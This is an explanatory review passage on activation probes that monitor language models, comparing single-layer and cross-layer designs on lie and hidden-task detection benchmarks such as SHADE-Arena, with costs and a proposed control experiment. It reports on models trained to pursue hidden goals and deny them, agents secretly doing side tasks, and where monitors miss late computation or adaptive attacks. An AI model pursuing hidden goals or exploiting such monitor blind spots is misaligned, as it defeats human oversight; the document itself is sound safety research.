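Averaging the scores of separate linear probes gives a weighted sum of the layers' states, which is the same form as one linear probe trained on all those layers jointly. The two methods differ in how training sets the weights. Each separate probe is trained to predict from its own layer alone, while a joint probe can use one layer's state to correct another's.

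For example, suppose one number in the stream varies between −10 and 10 from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons. Between layers 10 and 20, the model raises it by 1 if the prompt is harmful and lowers it by 1 if not. A probe that reads this number at only one of these layers does little better than chance, and averaging two such probes doesn't help. A joint probe can subtract the value at layer 10 from the value at layer 20 and get every case right. A signal like this would justify calling a monitor's evidence "cross-layer".

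*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper, describes linear probes for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probes performed worse as they read fewer layers. But a probe that reads fewer layers also has fewer weights. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, an all-layer linear probe has 188,416 weights and a one-layer probe has 4,096.

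Cross-layer attention probing (CLAP) is more flexible because it can weight layers differently for different inputs. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes how the probe treats a token's states at all layers as a sequence, compresses each one, and passes them through a small transformer. The probe is designed to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

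*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares CLAP with LayerMix, which picks a range of layers by cross-validation and averages separate probes. The paper's subtitle, "Why Simple Probes Suffice", states its general position. Both methods use the same stored states, so different inputs can't explain a difference in results. But CLAP's transformer probably has more parameters than a set of simple probes, so a difference may reflect capacity as well as how the layers are combined.

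### Four probes on the same six layers

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed comparison of probes that use several layers. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with a falsehood by the AI assistant. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply.

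The team trained four kinds of probe on these transcripts, all reading the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The parameter counts in the table are for a model with 4,096 numbers in each state.

| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six separate linear probes | The last one | 25 thousand |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages six separate small networks | The last one | 6.3 million |
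| EFC | Joins the states, then measures their average and how they vary together across tokens | The last user and assistant turns | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Alternates attention across tokens with attention across layers | The last user and assistant turns | 7.3 million |

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in half the runs, is also told to carry out a hidden one. The team used 14 scenarios and 700 runs per model. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe's best AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text.

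The advantage of reading layers jointly varied widely between models. The table below shows the percentage of steps each probe flagged after the hidden task began, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The first three models are Nvidia's, in order of size.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Nano | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 18.7 | 16.1 | 45.6 | 16.4 |
| MLPEnsemble | 23.2 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
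| EFC | 3.2 | 32.9 | 29.1 | 64.5 |
| Axial | 9.0 | 38.6 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

On Kimi K3, the two joint probes caught at least twice as many steps as the averaged ones. Their AUROCs were also higher on a second benchmark, BashArena, at 0.97 to 0.99 against 0.73 to 0.85. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe did best. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another.

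A better fit to the training data didn't guarantee better results on new tasks. On held-out transcripts from the training collection, the joint probes for Nemotron-3 Ultra reached AUROCs of about 0.998, while the separate linear probes averaged 0.969, but the separate probes did better on SHADE-Arena.

Even the large gap on Kimi K3 can't be attributed to layers alone, because the joint probes also read many more tokens. Parameter count is a less likely explanation for EFC's lead, since EFC has only about half as many parameters as MLPEnsemble. Training may also have limited the averaged probes' performance. The linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate the team tried, and the MLP probes for Kimi K3 used settings that ranked sixth of 32 for that model. In a separate test on Kimi K3, increasing the training set from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts raised MLPEnsemble's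 AUROC by 0.175 and EFC's by 0.002, so the averaged probes may need more data to perform as well.

The study also includes some single-layer results for models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Linear probes on the four deepest of the six layers had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, while the axial probe reached 0.94. The best and worst of these four layers differed by 0.12, more than the 0.08 between the best layer and the axial probe. For a model trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English, one of the single-layer probes scored higher than the axial probe, 0.79 to 0.70.

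In a related test, the team removed the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The four designs then had nearly identical medians, from 0.89 to 0.91. This may be because the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where a simple probe can read it.

### Why more layers might help

Averaging scores across layers can improve a monitor even if every layer carries the same signal. Suppose that at each of six layers, harmful prompts score one standard deviation above harmless ones on average, with normally distributed noise. A single layer then has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging all six raises it to 0.96 if the noise is independent between layers, but only to 0.78 if the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between layers. The noise is probably far from independent, because states at different layers share many writes. But even a small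 gain from averaging could look like a cross-layer signal.

Reading several layers also removes the need to find the best one. Developers usually choose a layer using validation data, and that layer may work poorly on a new kind of text. Even if an average over six layers never beats the best of them, it may beat the layer a developer would have picked. In the hidden-goal test, one layer scored 0.86 and another 0.74, and a developer could not have known which would do better without looking at the test results.

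Because of state sufficiency, layer 20 contains no information that isn't already in the states of all tokens at layer 10. In the subtraction example, a powerful enough probe could tell from layer 10 alone whether the model was about to raise or lower the number. A simple probe that also reads layer 20 gets the result of a computation the model has already done. A probe that reads only the last token can gain new information from later layers, because attention brings in content from other tokens.

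A probe that reads several layers together could outperform every single-layer probe even if each layer used only the output of the layer before it. Such a gain is therefore evidence about how easily information can be read from the layers, not about how local the computation is.

### A control experiment

To find out why more layers help, researchers could train three groups of probes on the same transcripts and the same tokens:

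1. probes on one layer, at several depths, with the best layer chosen on validation data;
2. separate probes on several layers, with their scores added;
3. probes that read the same layers jointly.

All three groups of probes should have the same capacity. A joint probe that compresses six layers of 4,096 numbers each into 64 features uses about 1.57 million weights for the compression. A one-layer probe uses the same number if it compresses its layer into 384 features, as do six separate probes in total if each compresses its layer into 64. Researchers should also train each probe from several random starts, since individual runs can differ substantially, and test it on text unlike the training data.

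| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups perform alike | Earlier gains came from capacity, tokens or a poor choice of layer |
| Added scores and joint probes both beat one layer | Layers supply separate evidence, or averaging reduces noise |
| Only joint probes beat one layer | The relation between layers carries the signal |

Researchers could separate the two explanations in the second row by averaging six probes trained on one layer from different random starts. This would show how much of the gain comes from reducing randomness in training, but not how much comes from averaging noise in the states.

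Researchers could also test the third explanation by training a joint probe on states from different prompts. Each training example would combine layer 10's state from one prompt with layer 20's state from another prompt that has the same label. The probe could still add up the evidence from each layer, but it couldn't learn to subtract one layer's value from the other's. If it did as well on real prompts as an ordinary joint probe, the monitor wouldn't need the relation between layers within a prompt.

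Existing comparisons cover parts of this design. Hollinsworth and colleagues held the layers fixed but not the tokens, and the comparison of CLAP with LayerMix held the stored states fixed but probably not the capacity. The tuned-lens test of prompt injection described earlier is less informative here because it reduced each state to a few answer probabilities.

### What a single-layer monitor can miss

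A probe at layer 26 can't read what the model first computes at layer 50. The state at layer 50 doesn't feed back into lower layers, so the late computation can affect layer 26 only at later tokens, through the words the model writes and then takes as input. If it never shows in the output, the probe may never detect it. This matters more for hidden intentions than for harmful requests, which are in the prompt from the start.

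A probe can also miss a value that an earlier layer has erased, as in the four-layer model described above. Reading a second layer, before the erasure, would help in such cases. If the model has several streams, reading the others might also help.

If the information is at another token, as with the planned rhymes described earlier, reading more layers may not help. The monitors in this section address this problem by reading many tokens, keeping a memory, or using a follow-up question.

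The benefit of extra layers is less clear against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged most of the recorded attacks on Beam that they replayed, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. The layer comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also used a fixed set of attacks.

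### What more layers cost

Monitoring with probes takes little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. The single-layer probe on Beam takes about 688,000 because it compresses the state and updates a memory. Beam uses 23 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so either probe adds well under a hundredth of a percent.

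Attention across tokens takes more compute than attention across layers. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, each block of the axial probe compares about six million pairs of states across tokens and only 36,000 across layers. The compute for attention across tokens grows with the square of the text's length, while EFC's compute grows in proportion to length.

In practice, monitoring slows a model more than the arithmetic suggests. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on one layer of Beam with 64 simultaneous users. Running the probe on one of the processors that served Beam cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to an extra processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. A probe on six layers would handle six times as many numbers, so the overhead could be larger.

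Training on long text takes more resources. At two bytes per number, storing states of 4,096 numbers for a million tokens takes about 8 gigabytes for one layer, 49 for six layers and 377 for 46. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, even with a single layer. A monitor in use doesn't need to store all these states if it can update its score token by token.

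Asking a model follow-up questions can take more compute than reading extra layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model process a question and two possible answers after every step. One of their models, Qwen3.5-397B, uses 17 billion parameters per token, so each additional token takes about 34 billion operations, tens of thousands of times as many as an all-layer linear probe uses.

Developers can also use the computation to have a second model check some prompts. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which their single-layer probe was least certain. The combination had a lower estimated error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.
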